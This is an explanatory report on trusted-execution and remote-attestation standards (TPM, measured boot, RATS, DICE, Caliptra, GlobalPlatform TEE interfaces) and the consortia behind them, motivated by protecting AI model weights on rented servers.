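# Trusted-execution standards from the Trusted Computing Group, GlobalPlatform, The Open Group and DMTF, and their extension to AI workloads

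## What is trusted execution, and who writes its standards?

Trusted execution means running code so that the rest of the machine cannot interfere with it, or so that an outsider can check which code is running, or both. Industry consortia have written standards for it since 1999, first for personal computers and smart cards, and later for phones, cars and servers. They include the Trusted Computing Group, GlobalPlatform, The Open Group and DMTF.

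A company that owns a valuable AI model may want to run it on a rented server. The model is essentially a file of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them over many examples. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests. Both run mostly on accelerators such as GPUs and TPUs, which are processors built for machine learning arithmetic.

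Encryption protects the weights on disk and on the network, but somebody else's computer has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. The operator of an ordinary server controls its operating system and hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), and so can copy whatever is in memory. The company therefore wants a server whose operator cannot read the weights, and evidence of this before it sends them.

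*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, includes almost the same case among its reference uses. A manufacturer ships devices containing a secret model, and its server releases the decryption key to a device only after establishing that the device is trustworthy. The customer holds the device in this example, rather than the cloud operator as in the rental case.

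### The building blocks

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, a change of one bit gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. A measurement is a hash of firmware (the low-level software built into a component), other software or configuration, which the machine records so that someone can later detect a change. It is useful only when compared with a reference value, the measurement expected from an approved component. A matching hash shows that the software is the approved version, but not whether that version is any good.

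A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. Certificates can form a chain. For example, a chipmaker uses its main key to sign a certificate for a factory's key, and the factory uses its key to sign one for each chip. A customer who already has the chipmaker's main public key can then check every signature linking a chip to the chipmaker.

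Each piece of software can measure the next before starting it, but nothing measures the component that starts first. That component is the root of trust. It is usually in silicon, and everyone else has to assume it behaves correctly. Birkholz and colleagues define it as a component that produces no evidence about itself, so somebody must vouch for it. In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022) argue for putting it in hardware because software and firmware give attackers more to aim at and are fairly easy to modify. A hardware root can give them less to aim at, provided its own code is small, which the definition does not require.

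The remaining building block is isolation, in which hardware rejects requests from outside a protected area of memory, or encrypts the area so that outsiders can read only scrambled data.

### Proving what was loaded, and shielding what runs

Two engineering traditions use these blocks for different ends.

One starts from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor that stores measurements and keys. As a machine starts up, its software records measurements in the TPM, which can later sign them for an outsider. The TPM depends on another component to supply the measurements, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. It also does not hide a running program from an administrator. In the rental example, a TPM could show that the server started exactly the software the operator promised, but the operator could still use that software to copy the weights.

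The other tradition starts from the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that keeps code and data out of reach of the machine's other software. Pei, Tschofenig and colleagues, in *Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (TEEP) Architecture*, give a banking app as an example. The code that authenticates the customer and handles card numbers runs inside the TEE as a "trusted application". The code that parses web traffic stays outside with the ordinary operating system, in the "rich execution environment". The developer decides how to divide the app. On servers, the protected area can be an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the cloud operator's software. Pei and colleagues also warn that TEEs from different vendors, and sometimes from the same vendor, have different security properties,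 so the label "TEE" alone is a poor guide to how secure a product is.

Isolation alone does not solve the rental problem either, because a remote customer cannot see whether it is switched on. The customer needs both isolation and proof, and the traditions behind them have grown closer. TEEs generally carry a device credential that nobody can clone, which lets them sign statements about themselves. On the TPM side, the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG TPM and TEE Secure Mobile Hardware* describes work with GlobalPlatform to ensure that a phone's TPM could run as a trusted application inside a TEE.

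Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish confidentiality (outsiders cannot see the program or its data) from computational integrity (the output came from running the stated program on the stated input). A TEE can offer customers both, but it cannot make a badly written program correct or stop the operator from shutting down the machine.

### Remote attestation, step by step

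Remote attestation is the sending of signed measurements to a distant party so that it can judge whether to trust a machine. The common vocabulary for it comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols and published the RATS architecture as RFC 9334 in January 2023. The roles, applied to the rented server, are these:

- The attester is the device that produces evidence, here the confidential virtual machine and the hardware under it.
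- The verifier is the service that appraises the evidence. The model's owner might run it, or hire someone to.
- The relying party acts on the result. Here it is the owner's key server, which holds the key to the encrypted weights.
- The endorser, typically the chipmaker, vouches that the hardware can measure and sign honestly.
- A reference value provider, often also a manufacturer, supplies the measurements that approved software should produce.

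One common form of the exchange runs as follows.

1. The verifier sends the attester a nonce, an unpredictable number for one use only.
2. The attester collects its measurements and signs them together with the nonce, using a key that the manufacturer arranged for the hardware to hold. The signed bundle is the evidence.
3. The verifier checks the signature, following the endorser's certificates up to a key it already trusts.
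4. It confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values under a written policy.
5. It signs an attestation result, which may be a plain yes or no or a longer list of findings.
6. The relying party applies its own policy to that result and releases the key, or doesn't.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, a dishonest operator could save good evidence on Monday, install altered software on Tuesday and send Monday's evidence again. Old evidence contains the wrong nonce, so the verifier rejects it. However, the nonce shows only that the attester signed after the verifier's request. The measurements themselves may date from when the machine started, perhaps months earlier, and the machine's state can change a moment after it signs. Birkholz and colleagues accept that such a change is always possible, and aim only for evidence recent enough for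 the purpose.

In the RATS architecture's passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back and shows that result to any relying party, much as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model lets the attester reuse a result, but the result can become out of date.

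A server with several GPUs contains several attesters. In the RATS architecture, a lead attester gathers evidence from the others, adds evidence about the layout of the whole device, and sends everything to the verifier. The architecture's example is a large network router with many slots, only one of which can communicate with the verifier. Composite attestation is an appraisal that covers several attesters and checks that they belong together.

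Attestation has two built-in weaknesses. First, it depends on the attester's signing key, so anyone who extracts that key can forge evidence at will. Second, physical possession of a device makes additional attacks possible, which is why Birkholz and colleagues say that an owner may reasonably trust machines on its own premises and distrust identical machines that belong to others. This is a problem for rented servers, because the party under suspicion has the server in its building.

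RFC 9334 also defines only an architecture, not message formats, so two products can both follow it and still be unable to interoperate. Formats, chips and interfaces come largely from consortia and vendors.

### The four consortia

**Trusted Computing Group (TCG).** Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in October 1999 to build security into PCs. TCG succeeded it in 2003 with 14 member companies, although Trusted Computing Group (2019) dates the group from 1999. TCG reported 122 member companies in 2019 and now reports more than 75. Members write the specifications in work groups, approve them by supermajority and license patents to one another on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Anyone may download the specifications for free. TCG's work centres on the hardware root of trust and covers the TPM, DICE (a lighter method for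 small devices) and formats for reference values. It did not set out to standardise a shielded environment for ordinary applications.

Visa founded **GlobalPlatform** in 1999 to maintain smart card specifications, and it had about 100 member companies in 2024, according to Wikipedia's *GlobalPlatform*. It standardises secure elements, the tamper-resistant chips in bank cards and SIMs, and the TEE in a device's main chip. GlobalPlatform's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports more than 15 billion devices shipped with its TEEs and lists a board of eleven that includes Arm, Qualcomm, Thales and Visa. GlobalPlatform has historically focused on cards and phones. It did not set out to record how a whole PC or server starts up, or to shield virtual machines in a cloud, though it now names "scalable compute" and AI among the fields its isolation standards serve.

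**The Open Group** is the largest and least specialised of the four. Indiana University's *What are the Open Group, X/Open, and OSF?* traces it to the 1996 merger of X/Open, which European vendors founded in 1984, and the Open Software Foundation, founded in 1988. Both worked on Unix. It has more than 925 member organisations, including suppliers, customers and academics. Its best-known standard in this field concerns the supply chain, meaning how a manufacturer keeps counterfeit and tampered parts out of its products. The Open Group did not set out to define security chips or an attestation protocol.

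**DMTF.** Hardware and software vendors founded the Distributed Management Task Force in 1992 because their tools for managing computers did not work together, according to IEEE's *Dmtf*. Its remit is still computer management. Its board includes Broadcom, Cisco, Dell, Intel and Lenovo, and its other members include NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Microsoft. Its security protocol, SPDM, lets components inside a machine authenticate each other, report measurements and set up encrypted sessions. DMTF did not set out to standardise isolation or decide which measurements are acceptable.

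The standards bodies have mostly avoided overlapping with each other's work. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) and GlobalPlatform signed a liaison agreement in 2013, according to TCG's *As the worlds of mobile and computer collide* (2019). In September 2026, TCG announced joint work with DMTF on device authentication.

But processor vendors, not the four standards bodies, designed the confidential virtual machine, which is what the rental customer most needs. AMD, Intel, Arm and IBM each have their own technology, and NVIDIA has one for GPUs. StandICT.eu's *Standardisation of Trusted Execution Environments / Confidential Computing* calls the approaches "diverse and often incompatible". The shared work it describes on software support happens mainly at the IETF, and an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium promotes it.

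### From consortium specification to ISO/IEC standard

A consortium's specification is not binding, but some laws and government purchasing rules call for ISO or IEC standards. W3C, the web's standards body, gives this as a reason for seeking that status in its *Selection Process*. ISO and IEC are the two main international standards organisations, and their joint committee, JTC 1, handles information technology. It offers outside bodies a fast track for what it calls publicly available specifications (PAS). Newberry (2023), in *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission*, describes this route as quicker than the ordinary process and intended for experimental or fast-moving technology.

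ISO/IEC JTC 1 first approves the consortium as a submitter, against an extensive set of criteria. The consortium can then submit a finished specification. It includes an explanatory report and either confirms that the conditions of its approval still hold or explains how they have changed, as Ecma International's *PAS Explanatory Report template* (2015) sets out. National standards bodies then vote on the text as a draft international standard.

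The vote may not add much scrutiny. When the consortium OASIS was preparing a cybersecurity submission, it explained in draft correspondence that the formal ballot goes to the full committee, not the security specialists, and that it would accept no substantive technical changes because it had already approved the work. An ISO/IEC number therefore shows that national bodies accepted a specification, not that they redesigned it, let alone that anyone has tested a product against it. The number also applies only to particular versions. The 2026 ISO/IEC edition of SPDM contains version 1.3.1 of the main specification, and DMTF continues to extend the protocol.

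TCG, The Open Group and DMTF appear on ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Approved PAS Submitters* (2025). GlobalPlatform does not, so it had no fast track of its own for its TEE specifications. GlobalPlatform's SESIP method for evaluating the security of connected devices became the European standard EN 17927.

The table gives the main dates. Those for the Trusted Computing Group's (TCG's) specifications come from its published history, and the 2026 entry for SPDM comes from DMTF.

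| Year | Body | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | TCG's predecessor; GlobalPlatform | Five PC companies form the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance; Visa founds GlobalPlatform |
| 2003 | TCG | Launches with 14 members and adopts the existing TPM specification |
| 2004 | TCG | Announces TPM 1.2 |
| 2009 | TCG | ISO recognises the TPM as an international standard |
| 2010 | GlobalPlatform | Publishes its first TEE programming interface, the TEE Client API |
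| 2014 | TCG | Releases the TPM 2.0 Library specification |
| 2015 | TCG; The Open Group | TPM 2.0 becomes ISO/IEC 11889:2015; The Open Group's supply-chain standard becomes ISO/IEC 20243 |
| 2017 | TCG | Announces the DICE architecture |
| 2019 | DMTF | Publishes SPDM 1.0 |
| 2021 | TCG | Publishes the DICE Attestation Architecture |
| 2023 | IETF | Publishes the RATS architecture, RFC 9334 |
| 2025 | TCG; DMTF | TCG publishes Attestation Framework Part 1; DMTF releases SPDM Authorization 1.0 |
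| 2026 | DMTF; TCG | SPDM becomes ISO/IEC 25706:2026; TCG adds algorithms meant to resist quantum computers to TPM 2.0 |

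## How does Trusted Computing Group hardware prove what a machine has booted?

A program cannot reliably check itself, because malware with the same privileges can switch the check off. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) describes this as the basic flaw of antivirus software. It adds that malware had also begun to target firmware and the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), which antivirus software rarely inspects. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) gives a computer a place outside its main memory to record which software it has started.

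### From TPM 1.1b to TPM 2.0

The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance released its first specifications in early 2001. Tech Monitor reported in 2003 that IBM was still the only company selling products that supported them. The alliance's steering committee could act only by unanimous vote, and its members had to disclose relevant patents but not license them. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), which replaced the alliance that year, required only a two-thirds majority and made licensing compulsory.

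In the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025), Dave Grawrock, who chaired the group that wrote the specification, recalls that at first "we didn't know what we were building". He also had to calm governments and companies that expected the chip to do bad things. Monty Wiseman, another designer, had to persuade five or six competing chip vendors, each with its own interface, to agree on one.

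According to Osborn and Challener, the TPM had to cost $1 or less per PC. The designers therefore made it a passive chip that only responds to commands from the computer's software. They also moved every function they could off the chip and into software. According to *History of the TPM*, the opening chapter of Arthur and Challener's *A Practical Guide to TPM 2.0*, this made the specification hard to read, and it still is.

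US export law also led the early TPMs to encrypt everything with RSA, a public-key method meant for very short messages. Exporters of chips with symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, had to keep records that PC makers would have found prohibitively difficult to maintain. The TPM had little storage, so it encrypted most of its keys and handed them back to the computer to store. RSA made this awkward, because a 2,048-bit key could encrypt at most 256 bytes in one operation.

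To save space, the TPM encrypted only *p*, one of the two large prime numbers that make up an RSA private key. The public key contains *n*, the product of *p* and the other prime, *q*, so the TPM could recover *q* by dividing *n* by *p* when it needed the key again. Space was still tight, and David Challener remembers sitting at a blackboard with Grawrock one evening, counting bits until everything fitted with about three to spare.

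**TPM 1.1b**, released in 2003, was the first version to ship widely. It could create and store RSA keys, record the boot sequence and attest to it. IBM put it into PCs first, HP and Dell followed, and by 2005 it was hard to find a business PC without a TPM. The group chose not to require resistance to physical attack and left manufacturers to compete on it.

**TPM 1.2** mostly fixed practical problems with earlier versions. Chips from different vendors had needed different drivers and wiring, so 1.2 standardised the software interface and most of the pin layout. It also stopped attackers from trying one password after another, which TPM 1.1b had allowed. Manufacturers had shipped each TPM's certificate on the computer's hard disk, and corporate IT departments erased it when they wiped the disk, so 1.2 gave the chip about two kilobytes of permanent memory that could hold the certificate.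 The new version also added direct anonymous attestation. Because 1.2 kept all the old programming interfaces, the specification became even more complicated.

**TPM 2.0** began as a response to an attack on SHA-1, the hash function that TPM 1.2 used throughout. Finding two messages with the same SHA-1 hash should take about 2^80 attempts, but in 2005 cryptographers published an attack that needed about 2^69, and by 2013 the estimate was below 2^62. The Trusted Computing Group's *SHA-1 Uses in TPM v1.2* found that random values and fixed data structures protected nearly every use in the TPM, apart from one corner case in a signing command. The group still began work on a replacement at once, because attacks improve over time.

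The design had only three bits to spare, so it could not simply replace SHA-1 with SHA-256, a stronger function whose hashes are 12 bytes longer. TPM 2.0 therefore encrypts each stored key with a symmetric key and encrypts only that symmetric key with the stored key's parent. This removed the size limit and let the designers redesign the specification from scratch. It now refers to a separate list of algorithms, to which TCG can add, instead of fixing them itself. Osborn and Challener describe how China, which required its own algorithms in commercial products, had to publish them before TCG would consider them. In 2026 TCG added algorithms meant to resist quantum computers.

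TPM 2.0 also changed how the chip decides whether someone may use a key. TPM 1.2 accepted only passwords and the recorded state of the machine, but the new version accepts rules that combine several conditions, such as "Alice's password and Alice's smart card, or Bob's password and Bob's smart card". The TPM stores only a hash of the rule, and later checks that the conditions somebody has met produce the same hash. Challener says he likes this change best, because previously almost every kind of object in the chip had its own form of authentication.

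### Measured boot, step by step

A TPM contains a set of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), each just large enough for one hash. Software cannot write a value into a PCR. It can only send the TPM a measurement and ask it to "extend" the register, and the TPM then calculates

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means placing one value directly after the other. A boot then goes as follows.

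1. The power comes on, the TPM sets the boot registers to their starting value, and the processor runs the root of trust for measurement. On a PC this is the first part of the firmware, which should be write-protected.
2. That code hashes the next piece of software, extends a PCR with the result, and only then starts it.
3. The new piece does the same for its successor, and so on up to the operating system.

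Each piece of software is thus on record before it has run a single instruction.

As a small example of the formula, suppose that registers and measurements have two digits. H joins the old register value and the measurement, in that order, into a four-digit number, multiplies it by 7 and returns the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. The approved bootloader has the measurement 41, the approved operating system kernel has 58, and an attacker's altered bootloader has 42.

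| What the machine measures | Register after the first measurement | Register after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Approved bootloader (41), then kernel (58) | 7 × 0041 = 287, remainder **93** | 7 × 9358 = 65,506, remainder **31** |
| The same two in reverse order | 7 × 0058 = 406, remainder **18** | 7 × 1841 = 12,887, remainder **83** |
| Altered bootloader (42), then kernel (58) | 7 × 0042 = 294, remainder **03** | 7 × 0358 = 2,506, remainder **81** |

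The first two rows contain the same measurements but end with different register values, because each new value is computed partly from the previous one. The final value therefore depends on the order of the events as well as on which events occurred.

In the third row, the altered bootloader has full control of the machine by the time the register reads 03. It can falsify every later measurement, for example by loading a malicious kernel and reporting 58 for it. But the register already includes the 42, and no command removes it. Restarting the machine clears the register, but it also reruns the write-protected code, which measures the altered bootloader again.

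The attacker can now succeed only by finding a value that moves the register from 03 to 93, where it would have been on an untampered machine. This is easy with the toy function. The attacker sends 32, since 7 × 0332 is 2,324, which leaves a remainder of 93, and the forged record then ends at 31 like the genuine one. The scheme relies on this being infeasible with SHA-256, where finding such a value would take around 2^256 guesses.

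The proof also depends on the first code that runs. An attacker who can rewrite that code can make it report a false measurement and start any software. Attestation needs a root of trust for measurement, which takes the first measurement; one for storage, which protects the measurements; and one for reporting, which signs them. The TPM supplies the roots of trust for storage and reporting. The measuring code is outside the TPM, and TCG does not fully specify it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) leaves its assembly to each system's designer. Two machines with identical TPMs can therefore deserve quite different amounts of trust.

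Under Secure Boot, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8, the firmware checks a signature on the bootloader and refuses to start it if the signature is wrong. Measured boot records everything without blocking any of it, and leaves the judgement to somebody else. The two methods work well together. Osborn and Challener call measured boot much more comprehensive, which is fair in terms of what it covers, but a machine gains little from the record if nobody asks for it.

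### The log, the quote and the keys

A verifier can learn very little from a PCR value of 31 alone. If the value is wrong, the verifier cannot work backwards to find which component changed. The computer therefore also keeps an event log in ordinary memory. The log lists every measurement, the register it went into and perhaps a hint about its meaning, such as "GRUB version 2.06" for a common Linux bootloader.

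The log doesn't need protection, because the verifier can detect edits by repeating the calculation with the logged measurements (41 and 58 in the example) and comparing the result with the register value that the TPM signed. If the two match, the verifier can compare each log entry with its reference value. The log also helps when components finish starting in an unpredictable order, which gives a healthy machine a different register value each time. For the same reason, TCG assigns different stages of the boot to different PCRs, so that a change in one doesn't affect the others.

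The signed statement is called a "quote". The verifier sends a nonce, software on the computer passes it to the TPM, and the TPM signs the nonce together with the requested register values. It signs with an attestation key, which it will not use to sign forged quotes made outside the TPM. Otherwise, malware could write a quote containing the register values the verifier expects and have the TPM sign it.

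The verifier still has to confirm that the attestation key belongs to a real TPM. Each TPM has a unique endorsement key, which the manufacturer certifies. The endorsement key does not sign quotes. In the original scheme, a service called a privacy certificate authority checks the endorsement key's certificate, confirms that the attestation key is in the same TPM, and issues a certificate that the attestation key is genuine, without identifying the TPM. A computer can have many attestation keys and use a different one with each verifier.

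The manufacturer can also tie a Platform Certificate to the endorsement key, listing the machine's parts and security features. Resellers that add a card or other component can attach signed amendments. A buyer can then check whether the delivered machine still matches the one that left the factory.

Attestation sends evidence to another party, but the same registers can also protect a secret locally, which is called sealing. Software gives the TPM a secret and specifies the PCR values required for its release. BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption product, seals its key this way, so if malware changes the firmware or bootloader, the register values change and the disk stays locked. A legitimate firmware update also changes them, so whoever manages the machine has to plan for it.

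Many processors now have a built-in TPM, which removes the exposed wiring between a separate TPM chip and the processor but makes the TPM depend on the processor's own isolation. In a cloud, a virtual machine usually gets a virtual TPM, which is software that accepts the same commands. The Trusted Computing Group's overview warns against assuming that a virtual TPM has a hardware root of trust behind it. The cloud operator's host software typically protects the virtual TPM, so a company renting a server for its model would need separate proof of that protection.

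### The objection that the chip works against its owner

A TPM keeps its private keys secret from everyone, including the computer's owner, and a remote company can use it to check what software the owner is running. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the idea "treacherous computing" because such a machine could systematically disobey its owner. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in a widely read FAQ that media companies could use it to enforce copying restrictions, software companies to lock in customers, and governments to censor documents.

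Much of the alarm concerned Palladium, a Microsoft project that became public in 2002. Microsoft planned to run selected programs in a part of Windows that the rest of the system could not reach, and to use a TPM to attest to them. By 2003 the company had renamed the project Next-Generation Secure Computing Base and hoped to support TPM 1.2. When Tech Monitor asked what made 1.2 better for this than 1.1, both Microsoft and TCG's chair declined to comment.

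One of the designers' three main replies was that a TPM only answers commands, so it cannot stop a program from running or delete a file. This is true, and Grawrock still speaks of "fearmongering". But Anderson was worried about what other people would do with the chip's answers. A film service needs only an accurate quote to refuse to serve computers with the wrong software.

Another reply was that use is optional. In TPM 1.1b, for instance, nobody could create an identity key (the earlier name for an attestation key) without the owner's authorisation. This reply is weaker if people's banks or employers deal only with machines that attest, because they then have little practical choice.

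A privacy certificate authority learns which attestation key belongs to which TPM and could tell others, who could then track the TPM. Hardly anyone set up such an authority, and privacy groups complained. TPM 1.2 therefore added direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is.

In DAA, each TPM has its own secret. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, signs the secret once without seeing it. The TPM can then prove to any verifier that it holds a secret signed by the issuer, using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The verifier learns that some genuine TPM signed the quote, and even the issuer cannot tell which. Putting the same private key in every TPM would also hide which one signed, but a thief who extracted the key from one chip could impersonate any of them. With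 DAA, if a thief extracts a TPM's secret and it becomes public, verifiers can recognise and reject signatures made with it.

DAA works well for its narrow purpose of hiding which machine is attesting. It doesn't hide what that machine is running, so it doesn't address Anderson's main complaint. The current TPM 2.0 profile for PCs makes DAA optional.

The fear that TPMs would enforce copying restrictions on PCs has largely not come true so far. Microsoft abandoned most of Palladium, and BitLocker became the best-known use of the chip. In 2015 Stallman saw no danger in the TPMs then on sale because the industry had failed to use them for copying restrictions, but he later described TPM 2.0 as exactly the threat he had warned of. Lukas Jäger, a researcher who contributes to TCG's specifications, told the Trusted Computing Group in 2019 that remote attestation was "powerful but uncommon".

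The fears about choice have proved more accurate. Windows 11 requires TPM 2.0, so buyers of Windows PCs no longer choose whether to have one. The online game *Valorant* will not run on Windows 11 without it, a mild case of Anderson's prediction that companies would check a customer's own machine before providing a service.

Whether this is sinister depends on who owns the machine and who needs protection. TCG's guidance distinguishes personal computers, which should not reveal their identity without consent, from equipment such as an industrial valve controller, which has no "right to privacy". A rented AI server is much more like the valve controller. The model's owner wants the server to keep secrets from the people who possess it, which is the property Stallman objected to.

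### DICE: keys that depend on the firmware

A TPM requires an extra chip or a fairly elaborate processor. Disk controllers, network cards and small sensors often cannot accommodate either, although they also run firmware that an attacker could replace. TCG developed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) for these devices. DICE needs very little hardware and treats a device's start-up as a series of layers.

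1. The chip contains a Unique Device Secret, a large random number that no other chip has. Just after power-on, only the DICE code can read it.
2. This code measures the first layer of firmware and hashes the measurement together with the device secret. The result is a new secret, called the Compound Device Identifier.
3. A hardware latch hides the device secret until the next restart.
4. The first layer starts, and receives the new secret but not the old one. It measures the second layer and hashes that measurement with its own secret to make a secret for the second layer.
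5. It signs a certificate that contains the second layer's measurement, erases its own secret and starts the second layer, which repeats the process.

As a formula, each step is

secret_new = H(secret_old || measurement of the next layer)

This has the same form as the PCR update, but it starts from a secret instead of a public value, so its results are also secret. Each layer derives its cryptographic keys from the secret it receives.

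The toy function from the boot example also works here. If the device secret is 27 and the firmware's measurement is 41, the first layer receives 78, the remainder when 7 × 2741 = 19,187 is divided by 97. If the firmware is altered and its measurement becomes 42, the first layer receives 85. On another chip with the device secret 52 and the original firmware, it receives 21.

Changing a layer's firmware therefore changes that layer's keys and the keys of every layer above it. Malicious firmware may still run, but it cannot sign with the keys of the firmware it replaced. The layer beneath will certify the new keys, but the certificate includes the new measurement, which will not match any of the verifier's reference values.

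The same property helps after a break-in. If an attacker exploits a bug in the second layer and steals its secret, the manufacturer can fix the bug, which changes the layer's measurement and gives it a new secret at the next start. The attacker cannot calculate the new secret without the first layer's secret. But every update, good or bad, replaces keys, and anything encrypted with the old ones becomes unreadable unless the designer has provided for it. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to keep the lowest layer small and avoid changing it.

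A verifier checks a DICE device by reading its certificates from the last layer back to the manufacturer. Together, the certificates identify the chip and every piece of firmware it started. The last layer also signs a fresh nonce with its own key to show that the certificates did not come from another device or an earlier start. With a TPM, a verifier in a simple case can look for one known-good PCR value. With DICE, the verifier always has to check the whole chain, because two chips with the same firmware produce different results.

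DICE suits chips without a TPM because it needs only a secret, a latch and some protected code, with no measurement registers or rewritable permanent memory. Unlike a TPM, however, plain DICE cannot protect arbitrary keys for applications. Each layer must also erase its secret before handing over control, or the secret will leak to the next layer. TCG's optional DICE Protection Environment addresses this by holding the secrets and giving each layer only a reference to its own. TCG has also specified a design between DICE and a TPM, Measurement and Attestation Roots (MARS), which puts a few TPM-like registers and a quote function directly into a chip.

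A single server may use several of these. The Trusted Computing Group's overview gives the example of a TPM for the operating system's secrets and DICE or MARS for the firmware in disk and network controllers.

### Caliptra

Large data centres buy processors, GPUs and storage drives from many suppliers, each of which used to build its own root of trust. The quality varied, and customers had few ways to judge it. In October 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced Caliptra, a shared design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into any of these parts. They worked through the Open Compute Project, in which operators of very large data centres and their suppliers develop hardware together. The first release, version 0.5, made a specification and initial circuit code public.

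Caliptra uses DICE. It starts from a device secret, derives keys for each layer of its own firmware, and provides a DICE Protection Environment for other firmware on the chip. A GPU, which has no TPM of its own, can therefore identify itself and its firmware through Caliptra, by a method that other companies' chips also use.

The open design lets outsiders look for mistakes in a component that everyone would otherwise have to trust without checking. Customers still have to trust the chipmaker to manufacture each chip according to the published code.

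### What the Attestation Framework and the 2026 drafts add

A TPM produces a signed set of registers as evidence, while DICE produces a chain of certificates, and a verifier for a modern server may receive both. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1*, published in November 2025, provides a common framework for the two. It mostly adopts the roles of the IETF's RATS architecture. Its main contributions are a clearer account of attestation without evidence and five short requirements.

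Sealing and DICE both let a machine attest to its state without sending measurements to a verifier. If a key works only when the machine is in an approved state, then successful use of the key shows that the machine is in that state. TCG calls this implicit attestation, and calls sending measurements to a verifier explicit attestation. Implicit attestation is convenient for a relying party, which only needs to check an ordinary signature. But a signature from a DICE key looks like any other signature, so a verifier can draw conclusions about the firmware from it only if it also has information that the key depends on the firmware.

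The framework's first part therefore requires an endorser to vouch for any implicit attestation. Every attestation capability must also contain a root of trust, which an endorser must vouch for. For explicit attestation, evidence must be authenticatable and protected against alteration, and the attester must have a cryptographic key for this purpose. These five requirements are modest, since a product could meet them all and still have a badly designed root of trust if somebody was willing to endorse it.

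The framework also covers evidence that goes out of date. In its example, a service updates a device's software after the device has attested, then notifies the attesting component, which takes new measurements and sends new evidence. Relying parties can repeat the check at intervals or subscribe to changes. For example, a device could notify its subscribers when it enters debug mode.

The Trusted Computing Group's draft *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) covers machines made of many components. Components that can sign their own evidence need a lead attester only to pass it on, while the others rely on a protected connection to a lead attester that signs for them. The lead attester's description of how the components fit together matters because one form of attack identified in the draft is to combine genuine components into a machine that nobody approved.

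A server can list its components by querying everything on its internal connections, but the list will omit any component that does not respond, and virtualisation can also hide part of the machine. The draft also separates claims about a class of product from claims about an individual item. A single set of reference values for a class covers every device of that model, which is practical for large installations and better for privacy, but a verifier cannot use it to determine which of a thousand identical devices has responded.

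The Trusted Computing Group's draft *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), released for public review in July, defines certificate fields for a component's vendor, model, version and hashes, among others. It also requires the evidence to include anything that affects a layer's secret, so that the keys and the evidence stay consistent.

Several other provisions would be useful to a verifier:

- **Warning flags.** A certificate can report that a component is in debug mode, is recovering from a failure or is otherwise insecure. It can also report that nothing measures the component again after it has been loaded into memory. A separate mask shows which flags mean anything, so that a verifier does not mistake "unknown" for "no".
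- **Revocation by measurement.** A manufacturer that discovers a dangerous bug can list the measurement of the faulty firmware, and verifiers then reject every certificate that contains it. It does not have to find and cancel the certificates of individual devices.
- **Integrity registers.** These named lists of hashes can record a series of events, such as updates made while the device is running. DICE evidence thereby gains something similar to the TPM's registers.
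- **Stored keys.** US government rules for cryptographic products require keys to come from an approved random generator, which may not produce the same key at every start. The draft describes how a device can generate a key once and store it under the protection of a DICE secret. If the firmware changes, the device either gets a different key or cannot retrieve the old one.

Both 2026 documents are drafts, and TCG tells readers not to design products from them yet.

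## What does GlobalPlatform standardise about a trusted execution environment?

GlobalPlatform standardises the software interfaces of a trusted execution environment (TEE). They cover how an ordinary program calls a protected one, which services the protected program can use, and how companies install protected programs on devices that customers already own. GlobalPlatform leaves the isolating hardware to chipmakers.

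### From operators' requirements to a standard

In the late 2000s, mobile operators wanted to offer payments and pay television on phones, but security hardware varied from one phone to the next. The Open Mobile Terminal Platform (OMTP), a forum backed by many of the largest operators, published common requirements in 2008. The revised edition, *Advanced Trusted Environment* (2009), calls an execution environment "trusted" if it resists a defined set of attacks.

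One of these attacks uses the phone's graphics chip. Games need to point that chip at different areas of memory, so a malicious game could point it at one that contains secrets and display them on the screen as raw data. The main processor's memory protection does not prevent this, because the graphics chip usually bypasses it.

OMTP defined two security levels, called profiles. Profile 1 covers software attacks and some basic hardware attacks. Profile 2 adds more sophisticated hardware attacks, such as probing the phone's external memory. OMTP intended it for valuable services such as mobile payments. Operators still preferred to keep their most sensitive code on the SIM card, which OMTP considered more secure. But a SIM has no screen or keypad, so it depends on the phone to provide them securely.

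GlobalPlatform (2008) responded that its existing device specifications could already meet the requirements, but it then wrote new ones. The TEE Client API of 2010 defined how an ordinary app communicates with a trusted application. (An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules that programs follow to use each other's services.) In February 2011, Trusted Logic announced the first product aligned with the Client API (Jacob, 2011). The Internal API, which defines the services available to a trusted application, and the System Architecture, which explains how the parts fit together, both date from December 2011.

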